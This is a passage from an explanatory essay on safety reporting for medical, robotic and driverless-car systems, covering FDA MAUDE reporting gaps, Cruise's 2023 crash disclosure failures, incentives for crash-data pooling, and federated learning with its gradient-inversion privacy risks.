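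MAUDE doesn't record how often devices are used, so the researchers took the number of operations from the manufacturer's publications. Reports of all kinds averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011, then reached about 1,000 in 2013. Injuries and deaths together stayed near 83 per 100,000 from 2007 onwards. If the robots had become twice as dangerous, injuries should have risen too, so a change in reporting habits is the likelier explanation.

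Reported deaths were nine times as frequent in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in the more common specialties. Those operations are riskier with or without a robot, so the difference doesn't show that robots are a bad choice for them.

The injury rate itself may be too low. Alemzadeh and colleagues assumed that few injuries were missing, because the law requires manufacturers to report them. But *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a 2019 KFF Health News investigation, found that the FDA had let the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot file a single public report for about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits, some dating back to 2004, and send the details to the agency in a spreadsheet. Alemzadeh and colleagues' study had found about as many injuries in 14 years of reports. Some of the alleged injuries may already have been in MAUDE, and an allegation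 is not proof, but anyone counting public reports would have counted all 1,400 as one. Alemzadeh told the reporters that she had not known about the exemption.

### The summary reports

The lawsuit exemption was one of several. The largest, called alternative summary reporting, began in 1997, when the FDA was receiving thousands of reports a month and had about 15 people to review them. Many reports were nearly identical. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, proposed that manufacturers instead send a periodic spreadsheet of well-known problems, so that reviewers could look for new problems and sudden increases. The FDA eventually granted 108 of these exemptions, according to *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, the June 2019 announcement in which Shuren, the head of its device centre, ended the programme.

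The arrangement made sense for the FDA's reviewers, who could see the spreadsheets, but doctors had no access to them. When a surgical stapler locked up during an appendix operation in Pittsburgh, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE for similar cases and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had either experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. Robert Califf, who had led the FDA until 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

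Secrecy also distorted competition. Medtronic, the market leader in staplers, used the exemptions until July 2017, while its main rival, Ethicon, said it had not used them. A surgeon comparing the two firms' public reports would therefore have seen only a fraction of Medtronic's malfunctions. A former device-company manager pointed out that sales representatives could print the public reports and leave out the rest. A pool that lets firms keep their reports secret makes the firms that report openly look worse.

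The FDA published the old summary data when it closed the programme. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents, including 2.4 million involving blood glucose meters and 2.1 million involving dental implants. ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* put the total above 6 million; the 5.7 million figure counts each report number only once. The files also recorded 176 deaths, although the programme's rules excluded nearly all deaths. The FDA reviewed the safety of staplers soon after the investigation and later placed them under stricter oversight.

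Summary reporting continues in a more open form. Manufacturers of more than 5,600 types of device, 87% of the total, can send quarterly summaries of malfunctions, but not of deaths or serious injuries. Each summary appears in MAUDE with the number of events it covers, so researchers can get the true count by adding up those numbers instead of counting entries. They still don't get a separate account of each event, which would be more useful to an engineer looking for causes.

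### Few reports on AI devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices includes both software that reads scans and machines that contain some AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 of these devices to MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. It found only 943 reports, about 91% of them malfunctions.

Two types of product, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a glucose meter that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, compared with 85% for devices without AI. Their own breakdown by product type contradicts the 98% figure, since the four largest types together account for only 82%. The reports are highly concentrated either way, but as with crash counts, a high number may only reflect heavy use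 or diligent reporting.

The event categories are also a poor guide to danger. Both deaths in the sample involved users of the glucose meter, and neither family blamed the device. One event marked as an injury followed a heart analysis that wrongly cleared a patient, but the company traced the error to a human analyst. A system for monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, both marked as malfunctions, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right person.

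The date of the event is also missing from 32% of entries, and the type of place where it happened is missing from all of them. The form's design probably explains part of the missing location data, because the question about location is in the section for hospitals and importers, and manufacturers file most reports. This omission is serious for AI devices because software that works well in one setting can fail in another.

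### Faults that no single case reveals

Suppose a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays misses 5 of every 100 cases, a rate its manufacturer has disclosed. The hospital then buys a new X-ray machine whose images look slightly different, and the program starts to miss 10. A radiologist who catches one of these misses can't tell whether it is one of the expected five or one of the extra five, and so has no malfunction to describe on a form about one patient.

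Babic and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. If a program estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because it also implied a 20% chance of that outcome. If the program estimates 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, but someone would need all 100 results to know that.

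Two kinds of change can make a model deteriorate after its release. In covariate shift, the patients change. For example, a glucose program trained on obese younger men might be used on older men who are not obese. In concept drift, the relationship between the patients' characteristics and the disease changes, as it might when a hospital moves a triage tool from general admissions to intensive care. Neither is an "adverse event" under the FDA's rules, so a manufacturer has nowhere to report it.

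Pooling would help detect this kind of fault, but the pool would need results from ordinary use as well as reports of failures. In the pneumonia example, a hospital would need roughly 150 confirmed cases for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 10%, using a one-sided test at the usual 5% significance level. At 15 cases a month, one hospital would need ten months to collect that many, while ten such hospitals with the same new X-ray machine could do it in one month.

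Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which customers use the device. They also suggest checking whether similar patients get similar results. These measures would be a real improvement, but as they concede, patients can change without the manufacturer's knowledge. The pneumonia program's manufacturer might never hear about the new X-ray machine, so hospitals would have to contribute as well.

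Recalls also indicate how much MAUDE misses. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 AI devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The study found no MAUDE report for 29 of the 43, and for 22 it also found nothing in the safety notices of 18 European countries. Matching records by device and firm name could have missed some reports, and a company may find a fault in its own tests before any customer does. Still, MAUDE probably gave outsiders little warning of most of these recalls.

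### What the FDA is changing

In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May. MAUDE was still in use in August, when *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) described it as updated monthly. The new system should publish reports almost immediately and make them easier to compare. However, it does not change what companies must report, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), so it will still not capture drift.

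A separate project is closer to what AI devices need. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported in November that the FDA had hired ECRI, a device-safety non-profit, to help develop a way of measuring how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. ECRI was still recruiting hospitals and gave no timetable. It has also extended its own device-problem reporting network to cover AI and has received the first reports.

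Monitoring after release matters more because few AI medical devices have been tested on patient outcomes. The FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices by December 2025, and Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three with studies of outcomes such as death or hospital readmission.

### Warehouse, delivery and humanoid robots

The FDA's malfunction rule does not apply to robots outside medicine. In American workplaces, the main federal reporting duty falls on the employer, who must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) about a worker's death within eight hours, and about a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. OSHA publishes reports of severe injuries, which robot manufacturers can search for accidents involving machines like their own.

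The OSHA reporting duty begins with an injury, so an employer has nothing to report if a warehouse robot's arm narrowly misses a worker. Under a rule like the FDA's, the manufacturer would have to report the near miss if it came from a malfunction that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. The OSHA duty also covers only workers, so it would not apply if a delivery robot knocked over a passer-by.

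A humanoid robot sold for home use would come under consumer law, which is closer to the FDA's approach. Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. But the law generally keeps those reports confidential unless the case leads to a recall or other formal action, so a competitor whose robot has the same defect may not learn of it in time.

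## Why driverless-car firms withhold crash data

Robotaxi operators record far more data about their failures than any regulator requires them to report, and they rarely share the rest. In 2023, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise also omitted the most damaging fact about a crash from a legally required report. Its punishment gave other firms a reason to be honest with regulators, but an honest firm may still have no reason to help its competitors by sharing data.

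### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries. Fortune (2024) called the crash the most serious incident in Cruise's history.

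Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the dragging to a mistake about where the woman was. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only her raised leg, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was programmed to clear the traffic lane. It was already in the outermost lane, but it kept moving because its map had mislabelled the lane's edge. It stopped when one rear wheel began turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking.

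Other robotaxi firms could use this finding. If their cars also move out of the lane after a minor collision, they would want to check that the software can tell a bump on the door from a person under the car.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate its dealings with officials. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors, and Cruise (2024) filed their report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had favoured a four-second clip that showed only the other driver hitting the woman, but that was before anyone at Cruise had learned of the dragging. Staff chose a 45-second video that included the dragging. According to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi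 Mess* (2024), they did not want anyone to accuse them of "hiding the ball".

Cruise employees planned to let the "video speak for itself" and wait for questions. In three meetings, including those with NHTSA and the California DMV, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that its car had dragged a pedestrian. City transport, police and fire officials saw the full video that afternoon and asked about the dragging.

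The DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the DMV the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol supported the DMV's account. Quinn Emanuel, which did not interview the regulators, thought Cruise had probably played the full video. It also found that the dispute hardly mattered, because Cruise should have described the dragging aloud. One Cruise employee recalled hearing that a colleague had said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting.

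Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although NHTSA asks on its form what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and in the second, a week later, Cruise said it had no updates. Cruise added the dragging on 3 November, after General Motors urged it to. However, Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the first day.

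The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show an intent to mislead. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That admission undercuts the firm's conclusion, at least for the written report.

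### What the omission cost

| Date | Authority | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding details for 15 days |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Omitting the dragging from two reports |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 | Submitting a false record |

The Commission imposed its maximum fine, $7,500 a day, according to Claims Journal (2024). The three fines totaled about $2.1 million. Cruise paid the injured woman much more, $8 million, according to SFist (2024).

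Losing its permit did Cruise far more harm. The DMV suspended it on 24 October 2023, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles. Vogt left, and in December the company cut its staff by 24%. Cruise never restarted its driverless service. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, blaming the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The crash was therefore not the only cause of the closure, but Cruise was much easier to close with no driverless cars on the road.

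### Would another firm learn to be candid?

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds for suspending Cruise. The company had misrepresented safety information, and its cars were unsafe, since one of them had driven on with a person underneath. Telling regulators everything at once would have removed only the first ground and might have brought the suspension sooner, so it is less certain than it seems that Cruise should have done so.

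Still, the omission probably caused much of the damage to Cruise. A Highway Patrol official told Cruise that the officials felt "punked", and Cruise's political consultant heard from the governor's office that the DMV was furious about the video. Regulators may let a company they trust keep operating while it fixes a fault, but Cruise had lost that trust.

The case does less to deter a firm from hiding a near miss. The dragging was likely to come out because there was a victim, and police and firefighters had come to the scene. If a car narrowly misses a cyclist who never notices, the only record may be in the operator's own logs, so nobody outside the company would know if its reports left the incident out.

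Dan Luu, a software engineer who summarized the Quinn Emanuel report, argues that Cruise behaved much as other technology companies do, and perhaps more openly than most. If so, a cautious competitor might respond by having lawyers check every word of its mandatory reports and volunteering nothing else. Its reports would be accurate, but engineers elsewhere would learn little from them.

Cruise eventually helped those engineers by publishing Exponent's analysis along with the law firm's report, and said it hoped the industry would learn from the incident. Prosecutors counted the publication in Cruise's favour. But Cruise published only after losing its permit, and it blacked out the software version and much of the description of how the car detects collisions. NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to report its mileage by postcode every 90 days, which the agency does not routinely ask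 of other operators.

### What twelve insiders said

Cruise's failure to speak up had a lot to do with poor coordination and a fixation on showing that the other driver had caused the crash. To find out why firms ordinarily keep data from each other, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve people from different organisations who worked with crash and near-crash data. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half for specialists in automated driving. The video interviews took place in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes. Two of the researchers then sorted the answers into themes.

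None of the twelve reported using outside data on dangerous events to design their cars, though they saw the benefits of sharing. One complained that companies in the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over". They also thought firms could solve the privacy problem, since most already blurred faces, and that some firms used privacy as an excuse. Sandhaus and colleagues identified two more serious barriers.

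Firms withhold crash data partly because a carefully selected set reveals how a company makes its cars safer. An engineer said in an interview that their team found serious cyclist and motorcyclist collisions by searching for people lying on the ground, since riders usually end up there. A competitor who received the resulting clips could work out the search rule. Another interviewee examined images that a model had got wrong, added similar ones to its training data and tested it again. Sharing the added images would show a rival the model's weaknesses and perhaps how the company fixed them. Data can also reveal the design of unreleased sensors.

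Firms also withhold data because they see safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Finding the important moments in a huge stream of recordings takes a lot of work, and one company had 600 to 700 people labelling data in the United States. One interviewee called data "the new gold", while another observed that "everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage". This secrecy is compatible with the complaint about duplicated effort, because recordings of ordinary streets are plentiful and repetitive, while the data firms guard are the rare failures.

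Twelve interviews can show that these motives exist, but not how common they are or which matters most. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, which may have favoured people unusually willing to talk, and the sample reflects a Western view. All twelve were engineers, researchers or technical managers. Company lawyers, who often have a say in what data is shared, might have ranked privacy and lawsuits much higher.

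### The incentive to withhold

A simple game shows why firms may not share data even when they would all benefit from sharing. Suppose two operators of similar size each gain 3 from seeing the other's data and lose 1 by revealing their own. The units are arbitrary, and the loss covers secrets given away, legal risk and the work of preparing the data.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
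| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

Withholding gets A 3 instead of 2 if B shares, and 0 instead of −1 if B withholds. A therefore gains 1 by withholding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both withhold and get 0, although they would get 2 each if both shared. People hurt in crashes that sharing would have prevented also lose, but neither firm counts their losses.

A pool can change this by giving access only to contributors. A firm that withholds then gets 0 instead of 3, so it does better by contributing if the other firm does. But if preparing the data reduces a firm's payoff by 0.2, the first firm to contribute loses that amount when no other firm joins. A steward can prevent this by starting the pool only once enough firms have promised to contribute.

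Stopping members from contributing only their least informative records is harder. Most small fleets never encounter a given rare hazard, so a member that reports nothing is probably honest, and the others can't easily tell when a member is withholding data. The pool would need an agreed list of events that every member must submit, and someone with the right to check the logs.

Contributor-only access also fails to attract a dominant operator. Suppose one company has driven so far that it would gain only 0.3 from a small rival's data but would still lose 1 by sharing its own. It would be 0.7 worse off if it joined, so it stays out, even though the rival would gain 2 and the two together would be better off by 1.3. Waymo is the closest to this position in the United States. It publishes its mileage and full accounts of its crashes, but its safety record is good, so the publicity probably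 helps it. Sensor logs of its failures would be more useful to competitors and do less for its reputation.

Economists had already studied this problem in computer security, where companies can warn each other about attacks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that sharing lets a firm reach the same level of security at a lower cost. But without a further incentive, each firm tries to use what the others reveal while withholding its own information. Firms that share also spend less on security, so overall security can rise or fall. A robotaxi company that expected to receive its rivals' near-miss data might similarly do less testing of its own.

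Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) were more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, sharing encourages firms to invest more in security, and it is most valuable for large firms and in highly competitive industries. The interviewees and the dominant-operator example suggest almost the opposite. This may be partly because a large robotaxi operator already has data on most of what a small one could report. A company also has more reason to help its competitors if their accidents scare away its own customers. Driverless-car accidents may have this effect to some extent, but after Cruise's suspension, Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco and had one fewer competitor.

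### Compulsory sharing

A law could make every operator share crash data, including the dominant one. The main objection is that firms may stop looking for risks they would have to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) analysed this effect in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*.

Suppose a carmaker can study how well its cars avoid cyclists, at a cost of 2. The result is equally likely to be good, which would bring in business worth 6, or bad, which would cost the firm 6 if it became public. If the firm can keep a bad result secret, it expects to gain 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1, so it does the study. If it must publish either result, it expects 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 − 2 = −2, so it doesn't do the study, and nobody learns how well the cars avoid cyclists.

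This example assumes that customers don't become suspicious of silence and that the firm gains nothing from fixing the fault. Polinsky and Shavell found that when firms are not liable for harm, or are liable only if they were negligent, voluntary disclosure can lead them to learn more than mandatory disclosure does. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, the two rules have the same effect, because the firm already has a good reason to find out about accidents it will have to pay for.

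A carmaker can end up with little to report if its cars don't send it crash data, as was the case with Ford's driver-assistance system. A robotaxi operator can't avoid knowing about crashes so easily, because its cars need cameras to drive and its engineers need the recordings to improve the cars. A duty to disclose would be more likely to discourage it from writing down why a failure happened than from recording the failure. Mandates therefore work best for facts the cars record anyway, such as mileage and hard braking, and less well for engineers' explanations.

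Firms that are required to report also tend to disclose only the minimum. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, a company lawyer drafted an explanation that the report to NHTSA did not need to mention the dragging, because its purpose was to notify the agency that a crash had occurred. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest separating the safety knowledge that firms must share from the design knowledge they may keep. This is sensible in principle, but a list of an AI model's failures contains both kinds of knowledge.

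### Keeping reports out of court

An engineer's frank account of a failure may become evidence in a lawsuit. Aviation's safe harbour protects pilots from the regulator but does not stop private claims. To reassure companies, lawmakers would have to limit the use of such accounts in court.

In the United States, a 1987 federal statute prevents people suing for damages from obtaining or using certain data about dangerous roads that public authorities compile for federal safety programmes. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a case about a fatal crash at a junction that a county had wanted federal money to improve. But the Court read the protection narrowly, so it does not cover accident reports that the police collect and hold for their own purposes. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes a similar distinction in medicine, protecting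 the analyses that hospitals prepare for safety organisations but not patients' original medical records.

A crash-data pool could copy this arrangement. The woman in San Francisco could still have obtained the video and the car's logs, but not any memo Cruise wrote for other operators about the error in its collision software. Protection would also give firms less reason to avoid investigating. In the cyclist example, if a bad result went only to a confidential pool and the firm lost 1 instead of 6, the expected gain from the study would be 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the firm would do it.

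Barring these reports from court could, however, deprive victims of important evidence. A memo to the pool might be the only clear proof that a company knew about a flaw before it hurt someone. A company might also try to hide embarrassing documents by submitting them, so the law would have to leave the originals open to the courts. Lawsuits can uncover failures too, as the roughly 1,400 injury claims against the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot did. And keeping reports out of court would not protect trade secrets, which worried the interviewees more.

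Drivers may also refuse to let a manufacturer collect recordings that could be used against them. One interviewee said that many rare events captured by privately owned cars are "technically illegal actions by drivers", such as using a phone. Any legal protection would therefore have to cover drivers as well as the firm.

### Paying for data

In the game, the dominant operator would join for any payment above 0.7. The smaller firm gains 2 from the exchange, so if it paid 1, it would still be better off by 1 and the dominant operator would be better off by 0.3. A government could pay instead, on the grounds that the public also benefits. Sandhaus and colleagues recommend programmes that help offset the cost of collecting the data.

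In practice nobody knows the real numbers, and the dominant operator has an incentive to exaggerate its loss from sharing data. Payment per record would encourage firms to submit many uninformative records and few revealing ones. A steward could instead pay more for events that expose faults in other members' software, which would better reflect their value, but those members would have to let the steward test their software. Taxpayers may also object to rewarding a wealthy company for describing its own mistakes. Payment seems most useful for covering the cost of preparing data, since an auditor can check labour costs much more easily than the value of confidential data.

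### Sharing the scene instead of the sensor log

Firms could also lose less by sharing if they revealed less. Sandhaus and colleagues propose shared virtual platforms containing dangerous road situations, so that companies can exchange what they know about them without exposing the models that handle them. An operator would submit a reconstructed scene, like those Waymo made of fatal crashes in Arizona, and withhold the sensor readings and its software's decisions.

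Making shared data somewhat less useful could be worthwhile if it also lowers the cost of sharing. Suppose a scene gives other firms of similar size a benefit of 2 instead of 3, but costs only 0.1 to share instead of 1. Each firm would then gain 1.9, slightly less than before. If the dominant operator's benefit falls in proportion, from 0.3 to 0.2, that benefit now exceeds the cost, so the operator has a reason to join. Access would still have to be limited to contributors, because a firm would save 0.1 by withholding its data.

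A reconstruction of the Cruise crash would include the woman, the other car and the Cruise car approaching at 19 miles per hour, but it could miss the sensor fault. Many simulations give the driving software the exact position of each object. In such a simulation, a rival's software would have the woman's position and would pass the test, even if the rival's real sensors would have lost track of her as Cruise's did. To reproduce the fault, the rival would have to simulate what its own laser sensors could detect at very close range, which is more difficult and expensive.

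A steward could obscure which situations are hard for a member's cars by removing the member's name and mixing in scenes that caused no trouble, though this would offer limited protection in a small pool. Sandhaus and colleagues point out that if regulators used the collection as a safety test, companies would have an incentive to take part to influence the standard. Companies would also have an incentive to submit scenes that their own cars pass and to tune their software to the collection.

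Universities could hold the scene data that firms share. Several interviewees said they would be more willing to share with academics, who offer a good reputation and are not direct competitors. But Sandhaus and colleagues want universities to refuse any agreement that does not let them publish adequate data, and that condition could deter the firms whose data would be most damaging to them.

Adding a short explanation to each scene would supply much of what the simulation leaves out. Engineers at other firms would know what to check from a sentence such as "The car lost track of a person after hitting her and then drove on", without needing Cruise's sensor data. But the explanation would also plainly disclose a failure, so firms would probably want legal protection for it even if they were willing to share the scene.

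## Federated learning: a shared model without shared recordings

In federated learning, operators train one model together while each keeps its own recordings. This discloses less than sharing even a reconstructed scene with a one-line explanation.

Suppose three robotaxi operators, A, B and C, want a model that detects dangerous road situations, such as a child about to step out from behind a van, in camera footage. A has 60,000 short clips that its staff have labelled dangerous or harmless, B has 30,000 and C has 10,000. The operators first have to agree on what counts as dangerous. They also need to use the same model design, because they will average their models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

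### One round of training

The standard method, federated averaging, comes from Google researchers who wanted to train models on people's phones without collecting their messages and photos. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, describe a process that repeats in rounds:

1. A central server sends every operator the current model.
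2. Each operator trains its copy on its own clips, often going through them several times.
3. Each operator sends back its new parameters. (Sending only the change, called the update, gives the same result.)
4. The server takes a weighted mean, which becomes the new model.

For each parameter w, the weighted mean is

w_new = (n_A/n) × w_A + (n_B/n) × w_B + (n_C/n) × w_C

where w_A is the value after A's training, n_A is the number of A's clips, and n is the total number of clips. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50, and local training moves it to 0.60 at A, 0.40 at B and 0.90 at C. Its new value is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.57. The server does the same for all the other parameters, of which there may be millions.

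C moved the parameter furthest, perhaps because its cars had met a hazard that the others had not, but C's result gets only a tenth of the weight in the mean. C's clips will move the parameter the same way in later rounds, so the shared model can still learn the hazard unless A's and B's clips move the parameter back. Weighting by volume makes sense when all examples are about equally useful, but a few clips of a rare failure can be more useful than thousands of ordinary ones.

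The operators also can't just average the detectors they already have. McMahan and colleagues averaged two models that read handwritten digits. The average was much worse than either model when the two had started training from different random parameters, but better than both when they had started from the same parameters.

### A driving experiment

Lian and López (2026), in *FedE2E*, tested how much federated training improves a model that steers, accelerates and brakes from camera images. They used four towns in a driving simulator to represent four organisations, trained a model on each town's data, and tested all the models on 220 routes. Each model's driving score combines how much of a route the car completes with penalties for infractions.

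| Training | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Best single town | 50.0 | 18.8% |
| Federated averaging, one round | 7.1 | 0% |
| Federated averaging, five rounds | 58.5 | 25.0% |
| FedE2E, five rounds | 60.4 | 27.0% |
| All four towns' data in one place | 63.3 | 29.2% |

After five rounds, ordinary federated averaging had achieved nearly two-thirds of the improvement from pooling all the data. After a single round, the averaged model could hardly drive. FedE2E, Lian and López's method, avoids this problem by using the organisations' models as teachers for a new one, which the server trains on its own driving data. FedE2E scored 55.9 after one round, so it could suit firms willing to hand over a finished model once but not to train together for months.

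The shared model did better than single-town models on some tests and worse on others. In emergency braking, the first-round FedE2E model succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 21% for the best single-town model. But one town's model gave way correctly in 63% of tests, compared with 47% for FedE2E and 37% for the model trained on all the data. These scores varied a lot between runs, but an operator should still test a shared model against its existing one before replacing it.

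Real firms would probably gain less than the simulated towns did, because all four towns used the same simulated cameras and model design, while rival robotaxis have different sensors in different places. The experiment also measured driving in general, not the detection of rare hazards. *FLAME* (Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar test for robot arms, with more than 160,000 simulated demonstrations, and reports both potential and "key challenges" for the standard methods.

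### Drug companies do it, robotaxi firms apparently don't

There seems to be no public example of rival vehicle operators training a model this way. The nearest case involves a single company, NVIDIA. Its *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes a system that trains the company's driving models on data from several countries whose laws restrict exports of personal data. The system had been running for over a year and had produced a dozen models, most of them at least as good as models trained in one country. NVIDIA passes the model from one site to the next instead of averaging the results, an approach that is practical with only two sites.

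In a project called MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022, ten competing drug companies used federated learning to train models on confidential measurements of how chemical compounds behave. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, all ten got modestly better models, closing about 4% of the remaining gap to a perfect score on one measure and 2% on another. But a former AstraZeneca scientist told Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, that companies that contributed a lot of data didn't gain much, while those that contributed a little gained more. A dominant robotaxi operator would likewise contribute more data than its smaller competitors and gain less from the shared model.

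In a newer and more successful project, AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and three other firms jointly trained a model that predicts how drugs fit onto proteins, using more than 20,000 private structures. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports that the model scored 11 percentage points higher than the best public model tested, and also beat any model trained on one partner's data. Apheris sells the platform, so it has a reason to choose flattering comparisons, but four large drug companies have since signed up for a second project. Public data on drugs are scarce, which makes rivals' data unusually valuable. The same may be true of data on rare road hazards, but not of data on ordinary driving.

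### How an update can reveal a recording

Operators calculate their updates from their recordings, so someone who has an update can sometimes use it to reconstruct the recordings. This is easiest with a very simple model, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a parameter, adds up the results, and adds one more parameter, the bias. When the model trains on one image, each pixel's parameter changes in proportion to the model's error times that pixel's brightness, and the bias changes in proportion to the error alone.

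Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the error is 0.3. The changes are 0.06, 0.27 and 0.15 for the pixels' weights and 0.3 for the bias. Dividing the first three numbers by the last recovers the image exactly.

Recovering a clip from a larger network's update usually takes a slower method called gradient inversion. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how the model's error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and an update from one training step is a multiple of it. The attacker might be whoever runs the server, who already has both the model and A's update. The attacker starts with an image of random noise, calculates the gradient that image would produce, and compares it with the real one. The attacker then adjusts the image to make the two gradients more alike, and repeats these steps thousands of times. If the attack works, the noise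 gradually turns into A's clip.

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) first demonstrated this by recovering images pixel by pixel and text word by word from gradients. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed high-resolution images and concluded that averaging gradients over several images or training steps did not protect users.

### When reconstruction works

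More recent experiments suggest the danger is smaller for images. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked three object detectors, models that find things such as cars and people in a picture. They made the attack as easy as possible by using one image per update and a single training step, and by giving the attacker the correct labels. All three detectors resisted the attack under normal training. One leaked faint shapes when the layers that rescale signals inside the network used fixed values, an unusual way to train it.

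Among modern image classifiers at full resolution, only one leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the update stopped the leak. An older design leaked small images, even from updates that mixed 16 of them.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, and *CENSOR* (2025) add further conditions. Together the three studies suggest the following pattern:

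| Condition | Easier to reconstruct | Harder to reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Images per update | One | Many |
| Image resolution | Low | High |
| Training before sending | One step | Several steps |
| Stage of training | Early | Late |
| Server's behaviour | Alters the model to make it leak | Follows the agreed procedure |

The detector in the example would be hard to attack, because each operator trains on thousands of clips before it sends anything. A server could attack more effectively by altering the model, but Guo and colleagues point out that the operators could detect this by checking the model they receive.

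However, these results may understate the risk from a competitor. Valadi and colleagues tested each setting on only one image and excluded attackers who already have a model of what the private images look like. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) explains that an attacker with a pretrained image generator can start from a plausible picture instead of noise, which helps when operators share only a small part of the update. Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because they need a suitable generator or extra data, but a rival robotaxi firm has millions of street images it could use to build a generator. Some of these attacks recover only the general content of a picture, though, so the generator might produce a convincing street that A's cars never visited.

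Text is more exposed than video to reconstruction from gradients. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) recovered meaningful text from language-model gradients that combined as many as 128 samples. Their main tests used single-step updates, which are easier to attack than those of federated averaging. Even so, AI developers who wanted to train together on users' conversations would have more reason to worry than operators who train on video.

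Doubts about leakage have stopped at least one project. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the updates might reveal personal data, and according to Valadi and colleagues, the project was not extended. Their own findings can't show that the regulator was wrong, because they cover images, not patient records.

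An attacker may also learn something useful without reconstructing any clip. For example, an update might reveal that an operator's dangerous clips mostly show cyclists at night. This would show a competitor where the operator's system is weak, and engineers told Sandhaus and colleagues that their firms protect this kind of information.

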